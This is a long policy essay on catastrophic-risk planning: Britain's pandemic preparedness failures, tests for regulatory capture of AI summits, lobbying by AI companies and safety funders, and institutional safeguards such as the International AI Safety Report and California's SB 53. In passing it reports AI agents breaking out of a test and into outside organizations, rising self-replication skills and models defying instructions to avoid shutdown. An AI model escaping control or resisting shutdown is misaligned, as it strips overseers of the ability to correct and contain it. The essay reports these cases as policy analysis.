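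A laboratory that can identify an unfamiliar germ helps regardless of where the germ came from, so the 5% figure doesn't show how much of the effort goes to deliberate release. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much countries spend on preparing for the worst pandemics. Suppose a $10 million laboratory tests for measles every week and for a new pandemic virus once in 30 years. An accountant could reasonably assign nearly all of the cost to measles, or assign it to pandemics on the grounds that the government would never have built the laboratory without the fear of one.

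Resources devoted only to the extreme case are easier to count, and there are few of them. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of about four people, while the WHO employs thousands. Defense and intelligence agencies also do a lot of work on this danger without publishing the details, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. Still, the convention shows that a subject can have its own institution and remain very poorly funded.

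The scores also measure whether a country has a capability more than how large that capability is. A team that traces the contacts of 50 patients well may earn a high rating but be useless when there are 50,000. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, put the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries. Both then had many more Covid deaths than their rankings suggested.

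Ledesma and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on the index, found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and unreported deaths. General capacity seems to have helped on average, but a country with plenty of it could still have the wrong plan.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain had a separate plan for a catastrophic pandemic, and it failed. This is the best evidence against the view that giving an extreme risk its own strategy is enough. The *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Britain's official risk assessments contained two infectious disease scenarios with very different death tolls.

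| Risk assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, at least 200 times the highest figure in the right-hand column. But British planners had already considered a much deadlier pandemic in the 2019 influenza scenario, which had about four times as many deaths.

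British officials had not planned to stop an influenza pandemic. The 2011 national strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those would die. Officials were to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. In the scenario for other new diseases, they assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. Because the plans included tracing only for small outbreaks and expected mass deaths only from influenza, nobody prepared to trace contacts on the scale of a pandemic. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett singled out the lack of a test, trace and isolate system that could be expanded quickly. Emma Reed, the official responsible for pandemic preparedness at the health department, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine with her.

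From 2008 to 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national plan for dealing with SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

The plan's narrowness came partly from all-hazards reasoning, so the case does not simply favour all-hazards planning over a narrow plan. Officials treated influenza as representative of every pandemic and meant the 2011 strategy to be adaptable to others. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies office from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. The system therefore used risk assessments to identify general capabilities and then relied on adapting them. She said that planning for more pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her office did not realistically have the capacity. This is a serious objection,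 but the inquiry answered that the country should have planned for more kinds of pandemic anyway, which leaves open where the staff would have come from. Some of the people working on pandemics had moved to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, the emergency that ministers were worried about in 2018 and 2019.

The same inquiry describes the opposite mistake in Wales. In 2014, the Welsh government's register of risks to its own work listed pandemic influenza as one of five examples of hazards facing Wales. The 2019 register covered every kind of civil emergency with the phrase "disruption event" and did not consider pandemic influenza specifically. Andrew Goodall, later the government's most senior official, admitted that the risks had been "too generalised" and had probably given false reassurance. This is a clear case of priority dilution, because the broader category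 still included a pandemic but did not require anyone to think about one.

In 2014 and 2016, the British assessments also excluded any event with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. An event right at that limit that would kill all 67 million people in the country represents an average of 670 deaths a year, more than the 200 deaths officials expected from an entire outbreak of a new disease. A cutoff is still understandable, because nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the system in 2021, cited that difficulty to argue against letting likelihood decide the priorities. Hallett agreed and wanted more weight on how bad an event would be and how ready the country was for it.

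Hallett recommended a single national strategy for all major emergencies, reassessed at least every three years, with a separate section and a range of scenarios for each emergency. This combines a shared plan with sections reserved for particular dangers, much as the health regulations name specific diseases. The UK government says it has since created a single Cabinet committee for resilience and brought more outside challenge into its risk assessment. In July 2025 it also published a Resilience Action Plan. A committee that oversees every emergency could give pandemics more attention from ministers, or it could repeat at a higher level what happened in Wales.

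### When shared capacity is enough

GAO found that terrorist attacks and natural disasters call for similar work in response and recovery but differ most in prevention. Every prevention capability on the American list was about terrorism, because intelligence may stop an attack but hurricanes cannot be prevented. An all-hazards program will therefore tend to spend on response, which serves the most members of the coalition. That suits emergencies a country can recover from, but it neglects those that must be prevented because recovery would be impossible.

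The size of a hazard also affects how much shared capacity helps. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a region has 1,000 spare hospital beds. A train crash needs 200 and a large earthquake 900, so the region can handle either. A severe pandemic needs 40,000. Another 100 beds would barely help, raising the share of pandemic patients with a bed from 2.5% to 2.75%. If the same money bought a testing system that halved the number of infections, the region would need 20,000 fewer beds. But the testing system would do nothing for train crashes, so the people who plan for them would vote for beds.

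Specialized systems decay when nobody uses them. The American responders GAO interviewed wanted multipurpose equipment partly because people stay competent with tools they handle every week. A testing network that processes ordinary influenza each winter is more likely to work in a pandemic than one kept in a warehouse. Shared capacity is therefore a sensible base for extreme events that resemble larger versions of familiar ones, as long as planners have worked out how to expand it. An event needs its own plan when it requires measures that responders would never practice in an ordinary emergency, such as closing the borders or tracing the contacts of half a million people.

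All-hazards planning covers some catastrophic AI risks better than others. If someone used a model to attack hospital computers, a government would need much the same help as after any other cyberattack. If someone used one to start an epidemic, doctors would need the same tests, vaccines and protective equipment as in a natural outbreak, although preventing the attack would take quite different measures. Loss of control has less in common with other emergencies. Ambulances, spare beds and stockpiles would not help anyone detect whether a model had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, or shut it down there. Governments would probably fund that work last from a general emergency budget, after everything that also helps with more familiar hazards such as floods.

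## Telling capture from a legitimate change of priorities

People often call a change "capture" when they dislike it. Campaigners suspected technology companies of steering the Bletchley summit toward distant catastrophes. Just over two years later, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the New Delhi agenda, which leaves catastrophe out, "AI-industry approved". Companies might gain from either agenda, but since people have made the same charge against opposite agendas, we need a test for capture that doesn't depend on which agenda the speaker wanted.

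Scholars of regulation also have trouble identifying capture. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese writes that people on the left see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while people on the right see it in strict laws that burden small firms. Most definitions require that an industry influenced officials, gained from doing so and harmed the public, and he thinks all three are hard to show. Researchers can count lobbying meetings, but to show influence they must also know what officials would have done without them. Gains can be unclear too. An industry that persuades a regulator to reduce a rule's costs from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion has saved money, but it is still worse off than with no rule.

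### A standard of proof

Two Harvard professors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), proposed a strict standard. They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and toward an industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges it should do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
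- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry wanted the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The last requirement rules out the common argument that an industry that benefits from a policy must have captured it. Almost every policy benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim quarreling with his son a few days earlier. The police should talk to the son, but the quarrel alone wouldn't justify a conviction.

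Evidence of intent isn't enough to show capture either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the federal railroad commission alone, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Olney was only making a prediction, though scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but think false alarms are much more common. They treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one.

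Judging capture in a coalition requires a benchmark other than the public interest, which members may understand differently. For government agencies, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the intent of the laws Congress has passed could serve as the benchmark. The nearest equivalent for a coalition is the last text its members agreed on, which for the Paris summit means the Seoul statements. One would then have to show that a priority in that text lost time, money or commitments to something a particular member wanted, and that this member deliberately caused the change, for example by writing the draft or paying the staff.

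A legitimate change can also meet this adapted standard for capture, such as when a member openly argues for a new priority and persuades the others. Unlike an agency, which can't rewrite the law it works under, a coalition's members can rewrite their own text, so one also has to look at how they did it. The standard also can't detect capture at a coalition's founding, because there is no earlier text to compare against.

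### What experts said about AI companies in 2024

Most research on capture in AI policy is about governments, but many of the same methods can be used on coalitions. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes from January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees looked at a table of ways to influence policy and said which mattered most at the time.

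Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A British expert, for example, described industry workshops that present certain AI harms to officials as the important ones. Advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in ten. Nine interviews covered information management, such as companies withholding details of their training data. Seven covered officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives, and seven covered influence over the media.

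Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the better-known theory that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors, and one of them thought it didn't apply to an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

The counts measure how many experts thought a method was important, not how often it changed a policy. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no single account of the public interest to measure capture against. Wei and colleagues add that some accusations of capture come from companies and seem to serve those companies' interests.

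AI lobbying has grown a lot since those interviews. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 figure was 26% of all federal lobbyists. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hires. But the count includes anyone who mentioned AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles in even one filing, and the clients include retailers and hospitals. It is therefore weak evidence of how many wanted weaker rules.

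Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). Some access doesn't appear in such totals. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Texas while Congress was preparing AI legislation. The aides met executives and lobbyists from companies, including Google and Nvidia, that wanted Congress to override state AI rules.

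Capture is hard to recognize consistently. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances. Two researchers read each article separately. Before they compared notes, they had chosen exactly the same methods for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. One of the methods is "government adopting industry framing", which could describe an official who simply agrees with a company. The 75 Reuters articles, which came from around the first three AI summits, averaged about two instances each for Bletchley and Seoul and three for Paris. The researchers don't claim to measure how much capture took place, and the rise around Paris could partly reflect what Reuters chose to cover.

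### Six questions to ask about a change

Intent is hard to prove, but outsiders can often check how a change came about:

1. Who held the pen? A drafter with a stake in the result had the means to replace a priority. This isn't proof, since somebody has to write the draft.
2. Did anyone announce and explain the change? Members can only contest reasons they have heard.
3. Did evidence about the risk change? If a danger has shrunk, the members have a reason to move on that most people would accept.
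4. Did the people affected have a say? They include people exposed to the old danger as well as those who would gain from the new priority.
5. Did the members revise old commitments openly or drop them in silence? A silent omission lets a government avoid defending a decision, or even admitting that it made one.
6. Did the dropped work find another home? If another body took it on, the coalition may have divided the labor sensibly.

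Adding up the answers would be misleading, because the questions test different things. New evidence, for example, has more to do with whether a change is wise than with whether it is legitimate. A government could believe that AI is as dangerous as ever and still openly decide that its people need access to the technology more. Moving the work elsewhere limits the damage but doesn't excuse a member who forced it off the agenda.

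| | Paris summit | New Delhi summit | EU code of practice | Nuclear freeze | Sustainable Development Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What lost priority | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination | A halt to building weapons | Possibly the subjects of the eight earlier goals |
| Who held the pen? | France, with comments from other governments | India as host; other governments' edits unknown | 13 independent experts | Two senators, then members of the House | Two ambassadors, for a group of 70 countries |
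| Announced and explained? | The new theme, yes, seven months ahead | The new themes, yes; the silence on risk, apparently not | Yes, with a further round of comments | Public votes; reasons for the softer wording unknown | Yes, over many months of talks |
| New evidence of a smaller risk? | No | No | No; the reasons were legal | No clear sign by 1983 | Poverty had fallen, but it stayed on the list |
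| Did the people affected have a say? | Partly, through a public consultation | More countries signed; their influence on the text is unknown | Partly; companies had extra meetings | Yes, through campaigners and local votes | More than before, but governments kept control |
| Old commitments | Company promises noted; risk thresholds dropped in silence | Not mentioned | Revised openly | Weakened openly | Mostly kept |
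| Another home? | Partly, in testing institutes and the EU code | The same, in part | Other laws, with gaps and delays | Arms talks, but not for a halt to production | None needed |

The evidence about AI risk grew while the summits dropped the subject. The first International AI Safety Report, published just before the Paris summit, described growing dangers. The 2026 edition, published before New Delhi, reported that models had become more capable and that some developers had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The drafters in New Delhi couldn't have considered the incidents that began in July 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organizations, but the Swiss hosts have had time to consider them before the Geneva summit.

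The Paris summit comes closest to meeting the adapted standard for capture, because France wanted a different subject and controlled the program and the first draft. But the founders had at least tolerated a host's power to choose the subject, so the new theme looks legitimate, even if it was unwise.

The omission of risk thresholds is harder to defend. No host had the right to drop the Seoul plan on behalf of the other governments, yet most of those governments signed a Paris statement that didn't mention it. They may have neglected the plan, which would make this dilution rather than capture.

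MacCarthy welcomed the Paris outcome because he thought fears of losing control of AI were far-fetched. Members could have accepted that reason, but the signatories gave no such reason in their statement. He also thought it would be unfortunate if AI bias lost priority along with extinction, and wanted testing institutes to assess it. Yet Britain's institute, which took in much of the work on weapons and cyberattacks, gave up some of the work on present harms. Kraus reports that it announced soon after the summit that it would not focus on bias, although the government had pledged in 2023 to study it.

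New Delhi can't be classified as capture or a legitimate change without the early drafts, but the EU code is better documented. Birhane and colleagues write that its drafters diluted it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. Discrimination did lose its compulsory place, but "each stage" goes too far, since the final text restored some of what the third draft had removed. The drafters made the change openly, so it looks legitimate, though their critics have good grounds to oppose it.

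### The charge against catastrophic-risk funders

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the opposite accusation. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Critics feared that the network would shift Congress's attention from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy to threats to human survival.

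Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a lot about AI catastrophe. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded new AI policy groups and reported that most of them also had links to the movement.

Sincere people can capture a policy too. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that activists might do so if they value safety more than the public does. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that well-meaning advocates can fill an agenda with potential harms and controls, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to bend the resulting rules in their favor.

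The critics have a reasonable case on drafting. The three senators who were helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licenses for advanced AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's website said fellows would help with "drafting legislation". The offices that replied said senators made the decisions or senior staff supervised the fellows, and one said its fellow did little work on AI. A researcher at RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said he had shared a detailed licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff. Like Olney's letter, the plan is evidence of what someone hoped for, not of what happened. RAND said its funders could not influence its conclusions.

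The network was more open than some accounts suggest. Fortune (2023) summarized the Politico article as describing covert influence, but Open Philanthropy (2022) had listed the $2,869,940 grant for the first fellows on its website, and Horizon's site named the offices where fellows worked. Still, someone who met a fellow in a Senate office would probably not have looked up who paid the fellow's salary. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico there should be "full disclosure".

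Horizon said it did not choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the program would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also promised "ideological diversity" and said applicants needed no particular worldview.

In 2023, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked what basis there was for claims of catastrophe. The question was fair then, though the safety reports and the incidents of 2026 have since made the subject harder to dismiss. Later evidence can show that a priority is justified, but it doesn't show that the priority got onto the agenda legitimately.

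People who worried about present harms did have a say. The AI researcher Deborah Raji attended a Senate forum, and civil-rights and consumer groups held their own briefing at the Capitol, though Raji thought the other side was much better organized. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported two months later that companies including Google and Microsoft were also helping to pay AI staffers in Congress, through a science nonprofit. This makes Open Philanthropy's method look less unusual, but it doesn't answer the objection to outsiders paying people who help write laws.

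The charge is weakest on changes in policy. Congress had no program on AI's present harms for the fellows to displace, and the Blueprint was not binding. President Biden's executive order on AI came 17 days after the article and covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models. The feared licensing system never became law. As of early 2026, Tanglis and O'Grady write, Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way. Work on present harms was also happening elsewhere, including in state legislatures such as California's.

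The fellows could still have changed what legislators talked about. Venkatasubramanian argued that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly, so even a few months on the wrong subject would do harm. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once. Comparing AI bills from offices with and without a Horizon fellow would be one test of the fellows' influence. But offices already worried about catastrophe may have been more eager to take a fellow, so the test would also have to compare each office's bills with what it was proposing before its fellow arrived.

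Critics also saw a financial motive. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and one of the foundation's program officers sat on Anthropic's board. Raji argued that a licensing system would entrench a few leading companies because only they could cope with it. A spokesman for the foundation replied that the rules would put unique costs on those companies. He denied any financial motive, and Moskovitz promised to put all returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. That promise addresses personal profit, but the foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

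That interest has since grown. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that its next $40 billion a year depends on two companies' stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A funder in this position has a reason to be gentle with AI companies, whatever its staff believe.

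Others now accuse the movement of being too hard on the industry. Wang's Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleges that effective altruists planned a campaign to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Planning a campaign isn't capture, and a mandatory slowdown would probably reduce the value of the listings that safety funders are waiting for. The two accusations therefore don't easily fit a single motive, although people in a large network may want different things.

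Safety donors are no longer clearly the weaker side. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the industry's main political spending group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the safety movement plans to spend that sum on AI journalism. In 2024, experts had listed influence over the media among the methods AI companies used. Unions, churches and parents' groups that join a coalition with these donors now have reason to ask who drafts the coalition's positions.

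## Rules that keep catastrophic risk on a broad agenda

A coalition can protect its founding subject without first proving that anyone is trying to capture the agenda. In the European Union's code, for example, a few severe risks stay on the list that companies must consider, no matter who joins the discussion. Governments and private groups have tried or proposed several other rules. Each of these rules excludes somebody, makes it harder for a coalition to change its mind, or does both.

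### A separate track for advanced AI

In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the AI summits into two tracks. In the first, a core group of governments would negotiate about advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best available today. In the second, a much larger group would discuss how these systems could serve the public, including who gets access to them.

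Their main reason was that the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all dealt with AI in general, while only the summits specialized in the most capable systems. They cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as an agreement that succeeded partly because its scope was clear. They also expected a small group to agree more easily, and advised governments to concentrate their political declarations on the first track.

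The suggested core has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Possible criteria for joining include a country's AI capabilities, experts, regulations and legal authority over leading developers. Those developers would also attend, as observers if only governments could be members.

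No African or Latin American country is on the list, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration. Velasco and colleagues anticipate the complaint about "a small club of rich countries" and reply that governments with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with broader AI issues. But they acknowledge that those institutions don't focus on advanced AI. Kenya, for example, would have no seat in the group that discussed how to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic.

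Only core members could host the summit, and hosting would rotate between regions. On a strict reading, this rule would keep the summit out of Africa and Latin America, which have no core members. It would also have excluded Switzerland, which isn't a core member either. The group could fix this by admitting more members, though it would then no longer be as small.

Three successive hosts would plan together, just as the three governments that successively hold the EU Council presidency agree on an 18-month agenda. A committee of core members would set the agenda for the first track, and the host would set it for the second. A small permanent staff would keep records and follow up on promises. Velasco and colleagues stopped short of proposing a fully independent secretariat because it would be expensive and governments might not trust the organization that housed it. China, for instance,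 might not trust the OECD because it isn't a member.

Under these rules, France would have had to persuade a committee before dropping the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. But France, India and the United States would all have sat on that committee, and hosts would still have had the final say over what their summits produced. The two tracks would therefore protect catastrophic risk better from newcomers with other interests than from founders who had lost interest in it. In Paris, the founders' aims seem to have mattered more than the newcomers'.

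The plan could also make hosting less attractive. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that leaders have put effort into the summits partly because each host could shape the event to suit its interests. President Macron might not have wanted to host a summit whose main subject other governments had chosen.

The first two summits already worked somewhat like this, with separate meetings for a smaller group of leaders, but later hosts have adopted little of the proposal. India's technology ministry made a closed-door dialogue on science and safety an official pre-summit event for New Delhi, according to the dialogue's organizer, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), but the summit's declaration four months later still left the subject out.

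In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still had host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, and renewed their case for two tracks. The informal trio of hosts is the closest the series has come to adopting their proposals. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions close collaboration with India on preparations, but that is much less than agreeing on a multi-year agenda. The Swiss plans published by BAKOM include two broad priorities and open consultations, but no separate track for advanced AI.

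A Swiss attempt to add a separate track for catastrophic risk would meet some resistance. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that participants in a discussion about the Geneva summit wanted a broader view of AI risk that also gave priority to near-term harms such as biometric surveillance. They would have reason to object if governments made their strongest commitments in a track that excluded those harms.

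### A scientific report with a fixed subject

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers can reduce them. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. This means a summit host that drops a theme from the program can't also remove it from the report.

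The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim edition in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, so it continued through two changes of summit theme. It was much less successful at getting ministers' attention, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it.

The report may have had more influence away from the summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a private discussion among policy experts in July. Participants thought that different international forums had begun to describe AI risks in similar ways, partly because of this report and a newer one from the UN. They also said that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules on reporting incidents draw on it. These are the impressions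 of anonymous participants, but the claims about Chinese and Californian law can be checked against the laws themselves.

The report's fixed subject has a drawback. The report doesn't weigh AI's benefits, which many governments had come to New Delhi to discuss, so they can regard it as written for others. It also depends on a few supporters. Britain provides the secretariat through its AI institute, and a later British government could stop funding it. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second, which the experts were still able to publish because the report, unlike a consensus text, doesn't need every government's approval.

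### Institutes that test models

In 2025 Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes and narrowed their remits. In February Britain shifted its institute's focus away from bias and towards security threats and crimes such as fraud and child abuse. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

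Testing for severe risks continued in both countries. The British institute kept studying loss of control under its new name. In December 2025 it reported that models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves had risen from about 5% to about 60% in two years. It also kept working on wider social questions; The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* lists the head of the institute's "societal resilience" work among the speakers at a conference.

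CAISI's predecessor had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An administration that disliked the term "AI safety" thus gained the right to test more companies' models than the administration that created the institute had.

The narrower remit probably helped protect work on weapons and hacking, because even governments impatient with talk of AI safety worry about those. But the British institute already had a large technical staff and close ties to the security services, so ministers might have kept it going under any name. Loss of control also fit poorly under "demonstrable risks", at least until OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026.

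A new administration can also move the work elsewhere. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, with CAISI's parent agency only advising them. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing and its connection to CAISI's evaluations is unclear. If the security agencies take over, they may test more thoroughly but publish less, which would make it harder for other countries and independent researchers to check the results.

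Because of the narrower British remit, people who worry about bias lost a well-funded public body that could have tested for it. The international network of institutes has a different problem with legitimacy. Nine countries and the EU formed it in 2024, and its members include Kenya but not China. Velasco and colleagues warned that China and other outsiders might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the network. In late 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Measurement is a less contentious purpose, but the new name no longer indicates which dangers the members should measure first.

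### Duties in law

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, whose priorities had shifted back and forth between war, terrorism and natural disasters, to assess risks that could seriously set back human civilization within the next 30 years. It names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Officials can't leave out a named risk because it seems too unlikely, as British planners could under their likelihood cutoff.

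RAND wrote the first assessment for the department and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covered AI as one of six hazards and found that the overall danger had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. The evidence on AI was much less certain than the evidence on asteroids, which astronomers can count and track.

The law requires a report on these risks, but it doesn't make Congress or the department spend money to reduce them. A new report is due only every ten years. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but for AI it means that the required assessment predates the agents that broke into outside organizations in 2026, and that the next one isn't due until the 2030s. The department could update the assessment sooner, but the law doesn't require it to.

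California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, puts duties on companies. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
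- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

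Because the definition is in the statute, a company can't satisfy the law with a plan about job training or energy use. Tanner and colleagues add that California and New York have coordinated on what counts as an AI incident, which makes it harder for a company to report the same event differently in each state.

The definition is narrow in ways some people will find arbitrary. It would cover a model helping a poisoner kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, but not a thousand separate incidents that killed ten people each, or a hiring system that unfairly rejected a million applicants. A state department must review some of the law's technical definitions every year, but only legislators can change them, and they could also weaken them. Several large companies want Congress to override state AI rules altogether.

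### The United Nations as the broad forum

When Britain limited the Bletchley agenda, it assumed that other bodies would deal with the rest. On August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The dialogue is open to every country, which might let a smaller forum concentrate on catastrophic risk. The panel's review of the science overlaps with the safety report. Yoshua Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

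| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The governments at Bletchley | The UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | More than 100 experts | 40 members from every region |
| Subject | General-purpose AI: capabilities, emerging risks and safety | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, in seven areas |
| Latest edition | February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |

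The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) addresses catastrophic risk in its summary, although the topic could easily have been lost among the panel's seven areas, which include health, education, the economy, human rights and culture. The panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says that there are no reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and describes laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

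This is much stronger than anything in the New Delhi declaration, although the panel's members come from countries as different as Burkina Faso, Chile, China and the United States. They serve in a personal capacity and don't have to endorse every point, so no government could veto a sentence by refusing to sign. These rules seem to have mattered more here than the number of countries the members came from.

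In return, the panel gave up the power to make recommendations. DFRLab had hoped in March that the UN, with the panel's help, would propose common safety frameworks and tests to make up for the lack of accountability in the New Delhi text. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought it would politicize their evidence. The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Its relationship to the older safety report is unsettled, and IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* finds "surprisingly little public discussion" of how such efforts could work together.

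The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News article, includes avoiding catastrophic harm in the meeting's central question. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of four themes, along with AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, and human rights and oversight. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, helped lead the work on safe and secure AI and later warned in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the risks were "at our front door".

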